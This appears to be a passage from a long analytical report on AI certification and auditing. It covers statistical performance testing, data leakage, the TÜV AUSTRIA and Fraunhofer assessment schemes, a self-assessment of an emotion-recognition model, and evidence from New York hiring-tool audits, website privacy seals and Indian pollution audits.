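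0.9999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

So she needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. Dividing three by the failure rate gives the approximate number, so a rate of one in a million would require about three million cases. If one failure occurs, she can still reach the same conclusion, but she needs about 47,400 cases in total.

These figures are minimums, and a product that only just meets the club's standard will usually fail the test. Software with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half what the club allows, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 visitors without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a rate of about 1 in 280,000. The tester would also have to spread her 30,000 cases over many matches and grounds, because visitors to a single sold-out match all share the same weather and cameras.

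### Leaks and other faults found in audits

Data leakage happens when information from the test data, or about the right answers, reaches the model during development. It inflates test scores, often unintentionally. Schweighofer and colleagues describe an early version of a 2017 model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its developers split 112,120 images from 30,805 patients at random, so the same patients appeared in both the training and test data. The model had learned to recognise features of individual patients, and its performance fell after the developers kept each patient's images in a single set.

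Copied data causes the same problem. Winter and colleagues describe several research papers that reported near-perfect predictions of premature birth from recordings of pregnant women. Premature births were rare in the data, so the researchers added copies of those recordings to balance it. They did this before splitting the data, so identical recordings ended up in both the training and test sets. In another case, a team in a competition to identify marine animals by sound reached almost 100% accuracy using only the lengths, time stamps and order of the audio files.

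Information from the test set can also leak into training during routine data preparation. A developer may use the whole dataset, including the test cases, to choose the most informative measurements. Someone forecasting share prices may split the data at random instead of by date, so that the model trains on prices from after the day it has to predict. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest training a model on one input variable at a time, because a very high score from a single variable is suspicious. Winter and colleagues admitted that their auditors could judge the splits of large datasets only qualitatively.

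TÜV AUSTRIA's audits have found plainer mistakes too. Some developers trained and tested a system only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, though they meant to sell it throughout Europe. Others used image filters to imitate difficult operating conditions, so neither the training nor the test included the real conditions. Auditors also found frames from one video in both the training and test data, test sets too small to support a conclusion, and developers who ignored systematic errors because the overall score looked good. In some cases a simple rule written by an expert would have been enough, without machine learning. Schweighofer and colleagues don't report how many audits they draw on or how common each mistake was, so we can't tell from their list how often AI products have these faults.

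Still, leakage is the best evidence for the group's position. The premature-birth papers included methods, data and impressive scores, and a reader could have found all the documentation in order. A test on newly recorded patients would have exposed the mistake.

### What TÜV AUSTRIA certifies in 2026

TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture, sells the method commercially as a scheme named TRUSTED AI. In a September press release, *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (APA-OTS, 2026), it told companies that they need not wait for finished standards. They can buy a gap analysis, which compares their product with the requirements, then a technical inspection, and then certification by TÜV AUSTRIA. TRUSTIFAI mentions numerous completed projects but doesn't say how many.

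According to TÜV AUSTRIA's *Solution* page, auditors review a company's documents and interview its staff after the company has gone through the catalogue of requirements. They then inspect the data, the model and the protection against manipulation. The certificate lasts three years, with a monitoring audit every year. The page limits certification to supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers. TRUSTIFAI later announced a wider scope that includes products that rely on generative models, in pressetext's *Geprüfte KI-Sicherheit statt Black Box* on 3 December 2026.

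The announcement and TÜV AUSTRIA's page both list 56 test categories. Only 12 concern the data, the model and its documentation, while 21 cover software security, 14 data protection and 9 ethics. Measured performance is central to the scheme's theory, but an auditor working through the catalogue will probably spend much of her time on other things.

A recent example is Entropia, software from Rabensteiner Engineering in Graz that forecasts heat demand and plans the operation of biomass heating plants. According to pressetext's *Vertrauenswürdige KI für die Wärmewende*, a release of 28 November 2026, it passed a TRUSTED AI inspection in which TRUSTIFAI checked its performance guarantees and technical boundaries. An inspection comes before a certificate in TRUSTIFAI's sequence of services. To use the result, a plant operator would want to see the guaranteed forecast error and the kinds of plant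 and weather it applies to.

The certificate has no special legal force. Schweighofer and colleagues state that the scheme is not accredited and does not replace an assessment by a notified body under the AI Act. The certifier's independence is also open to question, because TÜV AUSTRIA decides which companies get the certificate and co-owns TRUSTIFAI, which offers to help companies prepare for it. An accreditation body would want to know how the two keep these roles separate.

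### A domain written in words

The calculation depends on a definition that people have to interpret. If the stadium software's domain includes "evening matches", one tester may go to games under floodlights and another to games at dusk, and they could get quite different error rates. The p-values don't account for this disagreement, because each is calculated as if the tester had sampled the right games.

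Schweighofer and colleagues accept that nobody can express such a domain fully in mathematics. They borrow a solution from law, where courts judge a product label by what an average consumer would understand. They define the true domain as what reasonably informed users would collectively take the text to mean. This standard is workable for settling disputes, but a court applies it after the parties have disagreed, whereas a tester has to choose her sample beforehand. The certifier could check how well the standard works for testing by giving two laboratories the same definition, letting each collect its own cases, and comparing the scores. Schweighofer and colleagues report no such experiment.

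The objection is a reason to write more careful definitions, but it hardly supports issuing certificates without tests. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor also has to interpret a written scope, and her verdict includes no error rate that a second auditor could try to reproduce.

### Who pays for the answers

Someone has to supply a known right answer for every test case. Schweighofer and colleagues note that in drug development this can require a laboratory experiment for each case, and companies often buy the AI system to avoid those experiments. Nessler and colleagues concede that testing can take a lot of effort but reply that for many applications "this effort is inevitable". They allow some use of artificial test cases if the tester can justify it mathematically for the product being tested.

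The work needed to measure errors depends heavily on the type of error. At the stadium, the stewards' ticket checks already reveal false alarms, and 30,000 visitors may produce only a handful of checks. Fans the system misses are far harder to count, because the tester has to recruit volunteers. If a person has to examine each case for one minute, 30,000 cases take 500 hours.

Drug companies pay for trials because they can't sell a medicine without them. But most providers of high-risk AI will be allowed to assess their own systems, and a company that wants a certificate to show its customers can get one under ISO/IEC 42001 without collecting any test cases. Few companies have a reason to pay for a more demanding certificate of measured performance as long as buyers treat the two as equivalent.

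### Failures that random samples miss

Random sampling finds common errors first. Suppose the low sun shines straight into the camera for 1% of visitors, and the software then misses one banned fan in five. A random sample of 1,000 banned fans would include about ten such cases, with perhaps two misses among them, too few to reveal a pattern.

Nessler and colleagues allow the tester to draw more cases from critical conditions and correct for this afterwards. She might collect 500 cases with low sun and count 100 misses, a miss rate of 20%. Because low sun makes up 1% of the domain, it adds 0.2 percentage points to the overall miss rate, and she also learns that the software is unreliable in low sun. But she can do this only for conditions that somebody has thought of. Schweighofer and colleagues require the company to list abnormal situations and test whether the system detects them, which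 has the same limitation.

Deliberate attacks are even harder to test for. A banned fan can try different caps, glasses and make-up until the software fails to recognise him, and testing a random sample of ordinary visitors doesn't show how soon he will succeed. Nessler and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical test can't measure this risk. The 2025 version of their method also requires the auditee to run known attack algorithms against the model. A good result shows that the model resists those attacks, but an inventive opponent may still find another that works.

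Where a failure would be severe but too rare to measure, the designer may have to keep the model from making the decision. In Entropia, for example, the AI forecasts how much heat customers will need, but the plant's safety-critical functions run without it.

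## The case for assessing many properties against a catalogue

Entropia's designers made their product safer by keeping the AI away from the critical controls, which left the model's forecast error unchanged. A certificate based only on an error rate would not reflect this improvement. It would also miss some faults, since stadium software that rarely makes a mistake might still store every visitor's face or give stewards no way to overrule it. Supporters of assessment catalogues therefore treat trustworthiness as several properties, and want the company to argue for each one from whatever evidence suits it, such as a measurement, a design document or a written procedure.

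*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) sets out the best-known catalogue, which the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems in Germany first published in German in 2021. It is for developers as well as outside assessors, and it deals mainly with the product. In *How can the trustworthiness and transparency of AI systems be guaranteed?*, Poretschkin contrasts this focus on the product with audits of a company's processes, which rest on the assumption that good processes lead to good AI.

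### From profile to verdict

An assessment starts with a profile of the system, in which the developers describe what it does, its inputs and outputs, how people supervise it, whether it keeps learning in use, and where it should not be used. They also specify which components count as part of the system. In a self-driving car, Poretschkin and colleagues would include the pedestrian detector and the software that checks its output, but leave out the route planner.

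In the protection requirements analysis, the assessor then rates each of six dimensions low, medium or high, according to the damage a failure could do. The assessor can skip a dimension rated low, but must justify the rating in writing. For a program that predicts machine breakdowns, for instance, the assessor can usually skip fairness. Reliability can never be rated low, because if a system's errors did no harm, a random number generator could replace it.

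| Dimension | What it covers | Possible evidence for the stadium software |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Unjustified disadvantage to people or groups | Error rates for different groups |
| Autonomy and control | How people and the system divide the work | A steward's power to overrule a match |
| Transparency | Whether users and experts can understand and reproduce results | Logs that let an engineer rerun a disputed match |
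| Reliability | Correct outputs on ordinary and disturbed inputs, and realistic confidence | The miss rate under floodlights |
| Safety and security | Injury, damage and manipulation | A test of what happens when a camera fails |
| Data protection | Personal data and trade secrets | The rule for deleting visitors' faces |

The six dimensions contain 19 risk areas. In each relevant area, the developers identify the risks and set objectives for reducing them. They then choose criteria for judging success, which should be metrics with target ranges wherever possible. Finally, they list their measures, grouped by whether they concern the data, the model, the surrounding software or daily operation. Each measure needs a document, a test report, a process description, or some combination.

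One of the measures is a systematic search for weaknesses. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that separated ships from other objects. Its developers used heat maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most influenced the result, and found that the model was recognising the waves around the ships. They retrained it on pictures with more varied waves. A test set of ships at sea would probably never have exposed the fault.

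The assessor starts from the evidence and judges whether each risk area meets its criteria. She then rates the remaining risk in each dimension as negligible, acceptable or unacceptable. The system fails if the remaining risk is unacceptable in any dimension rated medium or high, and passes if every remaining risk is negligible. In other cases, it passes only if the developers can plausibly show that reducing the remaining risks would make another dimension worse. For example, a lender might accept a less accurate credit model because experts can interpret it.

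This rule exposes conflicts that a single score would hide. It also leaves a lot to the assessor's judgment, since the catalogue has no scale for weighing accuracy against interpretability. Two assessors could accept different justifications and reach opposite verdicts on the same file.

The catalogue also contains no pass marks. Poretschkin and colleagues left them out because a threshold that suits one application would be too lax or too strict for another. For example, engineers score machine translation from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a human translation. A German standardisation roadmap recommends a score of at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters. Where no such figure exists, the developers propose a target and the assessor decides whether their reasons are good enough.

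### The Swiss scheme

A Swiss research project called certAInty tried to give assessors more technical help. Its researchers worked with CertX, a certification company, and analysed 38 documents, including standards, EU legislation and the Fraunhofer catalogue. *AI Assessment in Practice*, by Forster, Schilling and colleagues, describes the resulting scheme. Each objective comes with "means of compliance", which are the procedures, documents or technical methods a company can use to show that it has met the objective. The researchers also identified 95 techniques for measuring properties such as robustness and explainability.

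The version they describe has 139 objectives and 260 means of compliance. Human oversight has 62 of the objectives, while safety has only two. Fairness and data privacy had no objectives yet, and Forster and colleagues point out that fairness has no universally accepted metrics. The Fraunhofer catalogue covers both fairness and data privacy, though it leaves the choice of fairness metric to the developers.

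certAInty's main practical advance is automation. When a developer changes the model's code or data, the project's software retrains the model, repeats the tests and stores the results. A certifier could use the same software to test a client's model. But the applicant still defines the expected performance and justifies the metrics, so certAInty, like Fraunhofer, leaves the question of pass marks open.

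Forster and colleagues tried their methods on software that classifies skin lesions and software that detects vehicles on construction sites. A project poster by Denzel, Forster and colleagues, *certAInty*, adds autonomous driving as a third trial. Neither publication reports the test results or whether any of the products met its objectives. The trials are evidence that the tests can run on different kinds of images, but it is still unknown whether the scheme can tell a good product from a bad one.

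### An art installation assessed on paper

*Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025) is the fullest published account of the Fraunhofer catalogue in use. The researchers applied the catalogue to RIOT, an art installation by Karen Palmer. A visitor watches a film about a riot while a webcam records her face. Software classifies her expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the result determines how the film continues. The software came from EmoPy, an open-source project that nobody maintained any more.

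The researchers had to work from articles, videos, published code and the lead developer's answers to their questions. They couldn't find out which model the installation used, so they assumed it was EmoPy's standard one. They rated the dimensions of fairness, autonomy and control, reliability, and data protection as medium, but examined only reliability and fairness to keep the work manageable.

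EmoPy did not pass. On reliability, the assessors concluded that it performed well enough for its purpose but needed more testing and better documentation. On fairness, they found no metrics and no analysis of which groups it might disadvantage, and judged that it could not be certified without major improvements. The assessment had to end there because EmoPy had no development team to make them.

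### What the documents had hidden

For their second attempt in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt the model themselves and named it EmoTorch. They first made a baseline version meant to behave like the original, then improved it and assessed it again on the same two dimensions.

The baseline classified 53.88% of its validation images correctly. Random guessing among the four emotions would give 25%, so the model had clearly learned something. However, its average confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to the emotion it chose, was only about 27%. A model that assigned the same probability to every emotion would have a confidence of 25%.

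Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities. With probabilities p₁ to p₄ for the four emotions, it is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

Entropy is 0 when the model puts everything on one emotion, and ln 4, or about 1.386, when it gives each of the four emotions 25%. The baseline's entropy was 1.38, so its percentages were almost those of a pure guess, even though its choices were right about twice as often as guesses would be. The accuracy figures and tables of errors in EmoPy's documentation do not show this.

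Autischer and colleagues conclude that the baseline wasn't dependable, but the way they trained it suggests a less worrying explanation for its low confidence. Training rewarded the baseline for getting the relative sizes of its four scores right, regardless of their overall size, so scores of 0.1, 0, 0 and 0 would count as exactly as good as 10, 0, 0 and 0. Softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, gives the first emotion 27% in one case and over 99% in the other. The researchers don't specify whether they used softmax, but if they did, the low confidence may largely reflect the scale of the scores.

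It is also unclear whether EmoPy itself had the problem. According to the first paper, the original network had 15,640 adjustable parameters, while the rebuilt baseline had about 1,700, so the two can't have been identical. Even so, the case shows a weakness in assessing from documents. The catalogue by Poretschkin and colleagues includes a risk area on uncertainty, and the researchers had already used the catalogue once, but they discovered the near-uniform probabilities only when they ran a model. The catalogue allows assessors to run their own tests for greater assurance but doesn't require them to.

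### The second assessment

The researchers then made many changes at once. They gave the network more than 300,000 parameters and used a training method that rewards the network for assigning high probability to the right answer. They added a third collection of faces and labelled the images by apparent gender, race and age to compare groups. They also trained the model on copies of the images altered to imitate poor light, blur, headscarves and caps.

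| | Baseline | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Mean confidence | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

Autischer and colleagues concluded that the improved model met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness. The model is probably better, but the gain in accuracy is hard to interpret. The baseline scored 53.88% on validation images from the old collection, while the improved model scored 68.19% on test images from the enlarged one, so some of the 14-point gain could be due to easier pictures. Running the baseline on the new test images would have settled this, but the paper reports no such comparison.

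An outside auditor would also ask about the altered copies. The 23,630 original images became 259,930 samples, or eleven versions of each. If versions of one face ended up in both the training and test data, the test score would be too high, as in the premature-birth studies. The paper doesn't say how the researchers divided the images. Accuracy was about ten points higher on the training data than on the test data, which makes severe leakage less likely but doesn't rule it out.

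The pass mark for accuracy was 60%. Chance is not a serious concern, since a score of 68% on as few as 150 independent images would show that the true accuracy exceeds 60%. But the catalogue sets no thresholds, so Autischer and colleagues almost certainly chose the figure themselves, and they don't explain why 60% is enough or say whether they fixed it before seeing the results. They also made an exception for blurred images, accepting an accuracy of 54.89% because the installation's operators can control blur. Accuracy was even lower for people over 70.

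A mistake in one visitor's film does little harm, so 60% may be a reasonable target for RIOT. But the same people built the model, picked the target and declared that the model had met it. They acknowledge that independent certification would add validation. The assessment is also incomplete under the catalogue's rule, because nobody has examined autonomy or data protection, which were both rated medium. Data protection is a significant omission because the installation films people's faces.

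### Whether the confidence is deserved

The researchers count the rise in confidence from 27% to 78.7% as an improvement in reliability. High confidence is useful only if it matches how often the model is right, a property called calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 90% confidence, about nine in ten are correct.

The improved model was 78.7% confident on average but right only 68.19% of the time, which suggests that it is overconfident. This is an inference from two averages, as Autischer and colleagues report no calibration test. The baseline was underconfident, since it was right about twice as often as its confidence implied.

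One of the metrics in the Fraunhofer catalogue, expected calibration error, would measure this directly. The tester sorts the predictions into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b, and N is the total. The invented results below have averages close to those of the improved model.

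| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 600 | 480 (80%) | 10 points |
| 60% | 400 | 200 (50%) | 10 points |

Overall, this model is 78% confident and 68% accurate, and its expected calibration error is 10 points. The calibration error cannot be smaller than the difference between average confidence and average accuracy, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out in the averages but not in the calibration error. If EmoTorch's two figures cover the same predictions, its calibration error is at least 10.5 points. The researchers describe the baseline's 27% as its confidence "even for correct predictions", so they may have averaged confidence only over correct answers. In that case the true gap is probably smaller, since models tend to be less confident when they are wrong.

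Confidence is also easy to change without improving the model. In temperature scaling, a standard correction that the catalogue recommends, the developer divides all the scores by the same number before turning them into probabilities. This keeps the four emotions in the same order, so every answer stays the same. A developer could use this method to raise the baseline's average confidence from 27% to 78.7% without correcting any mistakes. A certificate should therefore give little weight to confidence or entropy alone, and require accuracy and a calibration metric, each with its own limit.

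Calibration would matter more at the stadium. If the software shows a steward a match at 95% confidence, he may skip the ticket check. If such matches are right only 80% of the time, he will stop one innocent visitor for every four banned fans he catches.

### Whether the maker could approve it alone

Autischer and colleagues call their work self-certification, but in ISO/IEC 17000 terms it is a first-party assessment. They say it doesn't amount to compliance with the AI Act. A company selling this system probably couldn't assess it alone under the Act. Emotion recognition counts as a biometric use, so the company would need a notified body unless it had fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, and the Fraunhofer catalogue is neither.

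RIOT might avoid this requirement. The Act doesn't cover systems developed purely for research, and a seller could argue that choosing the next scene of a film is too minor to count as high-risk. But this second exemption isn't available for systems that profile people, and a regulator might well decide that reading emotions from faces is profiling. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned emotion recognition in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety purposes. The certAInty poster lists emotion recognition as prohibited without mentioning that the ban is limited to these settings.

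### The complaint about length

*AI Certification: Empirical Investigations into Possible Cul-De-Sacs and Ways Forward*, by Fresz, Brajovic and Huber, summarises feedback on the Fraunhofer catalogue from German firms in the car, finance and food industries. The firms treated the catalogue as a de facto standard but struggled with its length of roughly 160 pages. They also wanted specific tools and clear performance thresholds, and the catalogue was of little help to them during development.

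Part of the problem is how the catalogue is organised. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (Brajovic, Renner and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers have to consult all six dimensions to check their work on data. On their first attempt, Autischer and colleagues found nearly identical questions in different places and little guidance on how to answer them. An edition sorted by stage of development would remove some of this repetition without dropping any requirement.

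After the second attempt, the Graz researchers were more positive and found the catalogue most useful as a guide to building the model. Its fairness questions led them to label the images by group, and they wrote the documentation as they worked instead of reconstructing it afterwards. This is a good reason to use the catalogue early, though the evidence comes from one small project whose developers were already studying certification. They also had no comparison team working without the catalogue, so some of the improvements might have happened anyway.

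Shortening a catalogue can make it too vague to use. Know Center, Waxnegger and Kowald's institute, now issues its own seal, valid for 24 months, under its *Trustworthy AI Assessment Guideline* (2026). The guideline has applied since April and is only a few pages long. It lists seven principles, including digital sovereignty and sustainability, and sets no pass marks. Know Center assesses the system during research or at the prototype stage. After that, the company monitors itself and confirms to Know Center that it is doing so. An assessor has nothing to check under economic viability, where the only criterion is a statement that more autonomous processes lead to higher productivity.

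## The case that certificates give false assurance

A customer who sees Know Center's seal on a product can't easily learn that the assessor had nothing to check under economic viability. Sceptics think even much stricter certificates can mislead buyers, because certifiers depend on fees from the companies they assess. Certified products such as PIP's breast implants and the Boeing 737 MAX have failed disastrously, but one disaster doesn't show how often certificates are wrong, or why. Better evidence comes from studies of hiring software in New York, privacy seals on websites and pollution audits in India.

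### What the buyer can't see

The maker of the stadium software knows how carefully it tested the product, but the club that buys it doesn't. Economists call this an information asymmetry. In *AI Certification: Advancing Ethical Practice by Reducing Information Asymmetries*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) regard reducing it as a main purpose of certification. The club has to pick a good supplier and then check that the supplier keeps its promises. If it can do neither, a careful supplier gets little reward for its extra testing and may stop paying for it.

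Cihon and colleagues use the term credence attributes for hidden qualities that become visible only over many cases. A fan whom the software wrongly picks out can't tell whether it makes this mistake more often with people of his ethnic group, but somebody with records of thousands of visitors could. What they call Potemkin attributes, such as whether the company tested the software thoroughly before selling it, stay hidden from outsiders however long they watch. Buyers need certificates most for Potemkin attributes, but outsiders are least able to check those certificates. If a certifier overstates the software's accuracy, clubs may eventually notice, but if the company skipped its own review procedure, nobody outside it may ever find out.

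A certificate can be false because the company doesn't do what the certifier says it does. Even a true certificate can be useless if the certified practice no longer serves its purpose, a problem Cihon and colleagues call means-ends decoupling. For example, a scheme might require developers to use a particular dataset because it covers many demographic groups. Once a better dataset appears, the certified systems may perform worse than uncertified ones. Similarly, the stadium company that raised its own error limit for evening matches had its paperwork in order, but its software still picked out innocent fans.

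### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's law on hiring tools, Local Law 144, took effect in July 2023 and was the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial AI. An employer pays an outsider to examine its AI and publishes the result, which is close to certification except that no certificate is issued.

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. For tools that score applicants, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software without violating it. The city relied on job seekers to avoid such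 employers, and on embarrassment to make vendors improve their products.

For that to work, job seekers have to find the audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool replaces human judgement or weighs heavily in the decision, and employers judge this for themselves. As a result, two firms can use the same software when only one of them needs an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

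The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But Wright and colleagues report that auditors in a companion study, *Auditing Work* by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Withholding the audit can be rational, because the fine for one continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit that used the audit as evidence could cost far more.

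*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger collection of 116 audits published up to November 2024. Its results look worse, with at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. The two findings contradict each other less than they seem to, because a single audit contains many ratios and one below 0.8 is enough to put it in the 53%.

Even the good ratios may be unreliable, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If x applicants are missing from the figures and might all belong to one group, that group's true selection rate lies within these limits:

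selected / (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

Suppose the software advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and another 20 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 20 were women and the software advanced them, the ratio would rise to 1.08. If it rejected them all, the women's rate would be 45 out of 120, or 37.5%, and the ratio would drop to 0.75. Under this last, extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios that could be checked might really be below 0.8. Under a milder one, in which the missing applicants are split among the groups in the same proportions as the others, the figure is 28%.

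Some audits contained no information about the software's real decisions. Auditors may use "test data" when an employer has too few past applicants, and 16% of the reports used it. Gerchick and colleagues found cases in which the auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores favour no group on average, so such an audit will usually find little bias however the real tool behaves.

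*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules largely leave auditors to decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another had a client that lacked data on applicants' gender and assumed an even split because about half the national population is female.

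The city also didn't catch many mistakes. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by the state comptroller, who audits public agencies. The city's consumer protection department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% of them never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

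New York's law is the best example of a rule that can be followed without achieving its purpose, because an employer can obey it completely without making its hiring any fairer. It is weaker evidence about certificates with a pass mark, because the law set none. A pass mark would have closed the most obvious gap, but it would also have given employers a stronger reason to look for a lenient auditor. Employers' freedom to decide whether the law applied to them is more directly relevant, because a company seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also chooses which activities the auditor will examine. The EU's exemption for systems that play a minor part in decisions similarly gives providers a reason to understate their products' role.

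### Seals on untrustworthy websites

A lenient certifier can attract dishonest applicants, because a dishonest shop gains more than a reputable one from looking reputable and is unlikely to be turned down. Economists call this adverse selection. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, looked for it among the privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors.

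He began with the condition a seal must meet to be informative. Let t mean that a site is trustworthy and s that it carries the seal. By Bayes' rule, a visitor who sees the seal should believe that the site is trustworthy with probability

P(t|s) = P(s|t) P(t) / [P(s|t) P(t) + P(s|not t) P(not t)]

Seeing the seal raises a visitor's belief that a site is trustworthy, from P(t) to P(t|s), only if trustworthy sites are more likely to carry the seal than untrustworthy ones, meaning that P(s|t) is greater than P(s|not t).

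Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically, to find out which sites deserved trust. SiteAdvisor's systems entered a new email address in each site's forms and counted the messages that followed. They also installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware. Edelman compared about half a million popular sites, using the membership lists of two seals.

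| Group of sites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 (2.5%) |

About 38 in 10,000 untrustworthy sites carried TRUSTe's seal, compared with 17 in 10,000 trustworthy ones, so a well-informed visitor should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing it. The pattern remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or email forms.

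TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves and had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail, and its members did better, but only three of them were untrustworthy sites, so the difference could be due to chance. Its strictness also led to a backlog of applications, and it issued only 631 certificates before closing the programme to new applicants.

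TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to get the seal and that every certified site had to change something first. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the comparison, since a site can rewrite its privacy policy and go on sending spam. The stronger objection is that SiteAdvisor measured practices that TRUSTe's rules didn't restrict. One certified site, Maxmoolah, could share a new user's address with so many partners that 485 emails arrived in a week, and its privacy policy allowed this. So the study doesn't completely isolate adverse selection, because some of these sites may have followed every rule of a seal that covered the wrong things. Edelman also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

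Edelman suggests that when some users are naive or learn slowly, it can take a long time for visitors to ignore uninformative seals and for companies to stop paying for them. A scheme's first members may be good companies, which give it a reputation that worse ones can later exploit. The untrustworthy share of TRUSTe's members rose from zero of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. This trend is approximate because Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour.

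An accredited ISO/IEC 42001 audit is much harder to pass than a self-assessment, which should keep out some of the worst applicants. But unaccredited bodies can sell AI seals too, and many buyers wouldn't know the difference. It is unclear how buyers interpret AI certificates, but Integral Ad Science's claim that its management certificate shows safe use of AI suggests that companies expect buyers to interpret them generously.

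### When the auditor works for the audited

A certifier that refuses many applicants may lose business to one that refuses fewer. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, collected evidence of this from other industries. Car owners tend to stop using emissions-testing stations that fail their cars, and stations that can sell drivers other services are more likely to pass cars that exceed emissions limits.

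New York's AI auditors work under similar pressures. Many of the 17 experts and practitioners whom Groves and colleagues interviewed had audited companies they already worked with, and some sold advice alongside the audit. Two who sold advice said it paid better than auditing. They declined to call themselves auditors because they thought an independent auditor shouldn't advise the company. A few employers had asked another of their own departments to do the audit, arguing that it was independent enough. ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers from this kind of consulting for their clients, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier.

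The best evidence on what happens when this arrangement changes comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire auditors to measure their emissions in three seasons of the year and report to the state regulator. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit one plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Yet plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements.

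Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to run a two-year randomised trial at 473 plants, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. A new auditing system applied to 233 of the plants, according to 3ie, which helped fund the work. At these plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Independent technicians made unannounced visits to repeat some of the readings, with a 20% chance of a recheck. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy in those rechecks. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

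Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just within it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do this. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement wasn't due only to better auditors. Plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

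The trial doesn't show that payment alone was to blame. Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they couldn't measure the effect of each, though they have non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. The trial is still the strongest of these studies, because the researchers randomly assigned plants to the new system and tracked its effects through to pollution.

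Gujarat's approach to auditing carries over best to certificates based on measured performance. If a laboratory certifies that the stadium software misses at most 5% of banned fans, a second laboratory can draw new cases and check whether the result is similar. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor's judgement is harder to recheck, since a second auditor might sample different files and disagree in good faith. Gujarat's regulator also punished plants that greatly exceeded the limits, which gave them a reason to clean up once the reports became accurate. A voluntary AI certificate carries no such penalty, so a company that dislikes its result may withdraw.

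### Redesigning the audit

Supporters of certification can answer that these are design faults. The trial in Gujarat supports them, because auditors doing the same kind of audit reported far more honestly under better rules. Cihon and colleagues also cite studies of ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, in which certified companies more often had the required practices and companies with those practices had better environmental results. These are correlations, and careful companies may be more likely to seek certification, but they suggest that adverse selection isn't inevitable.

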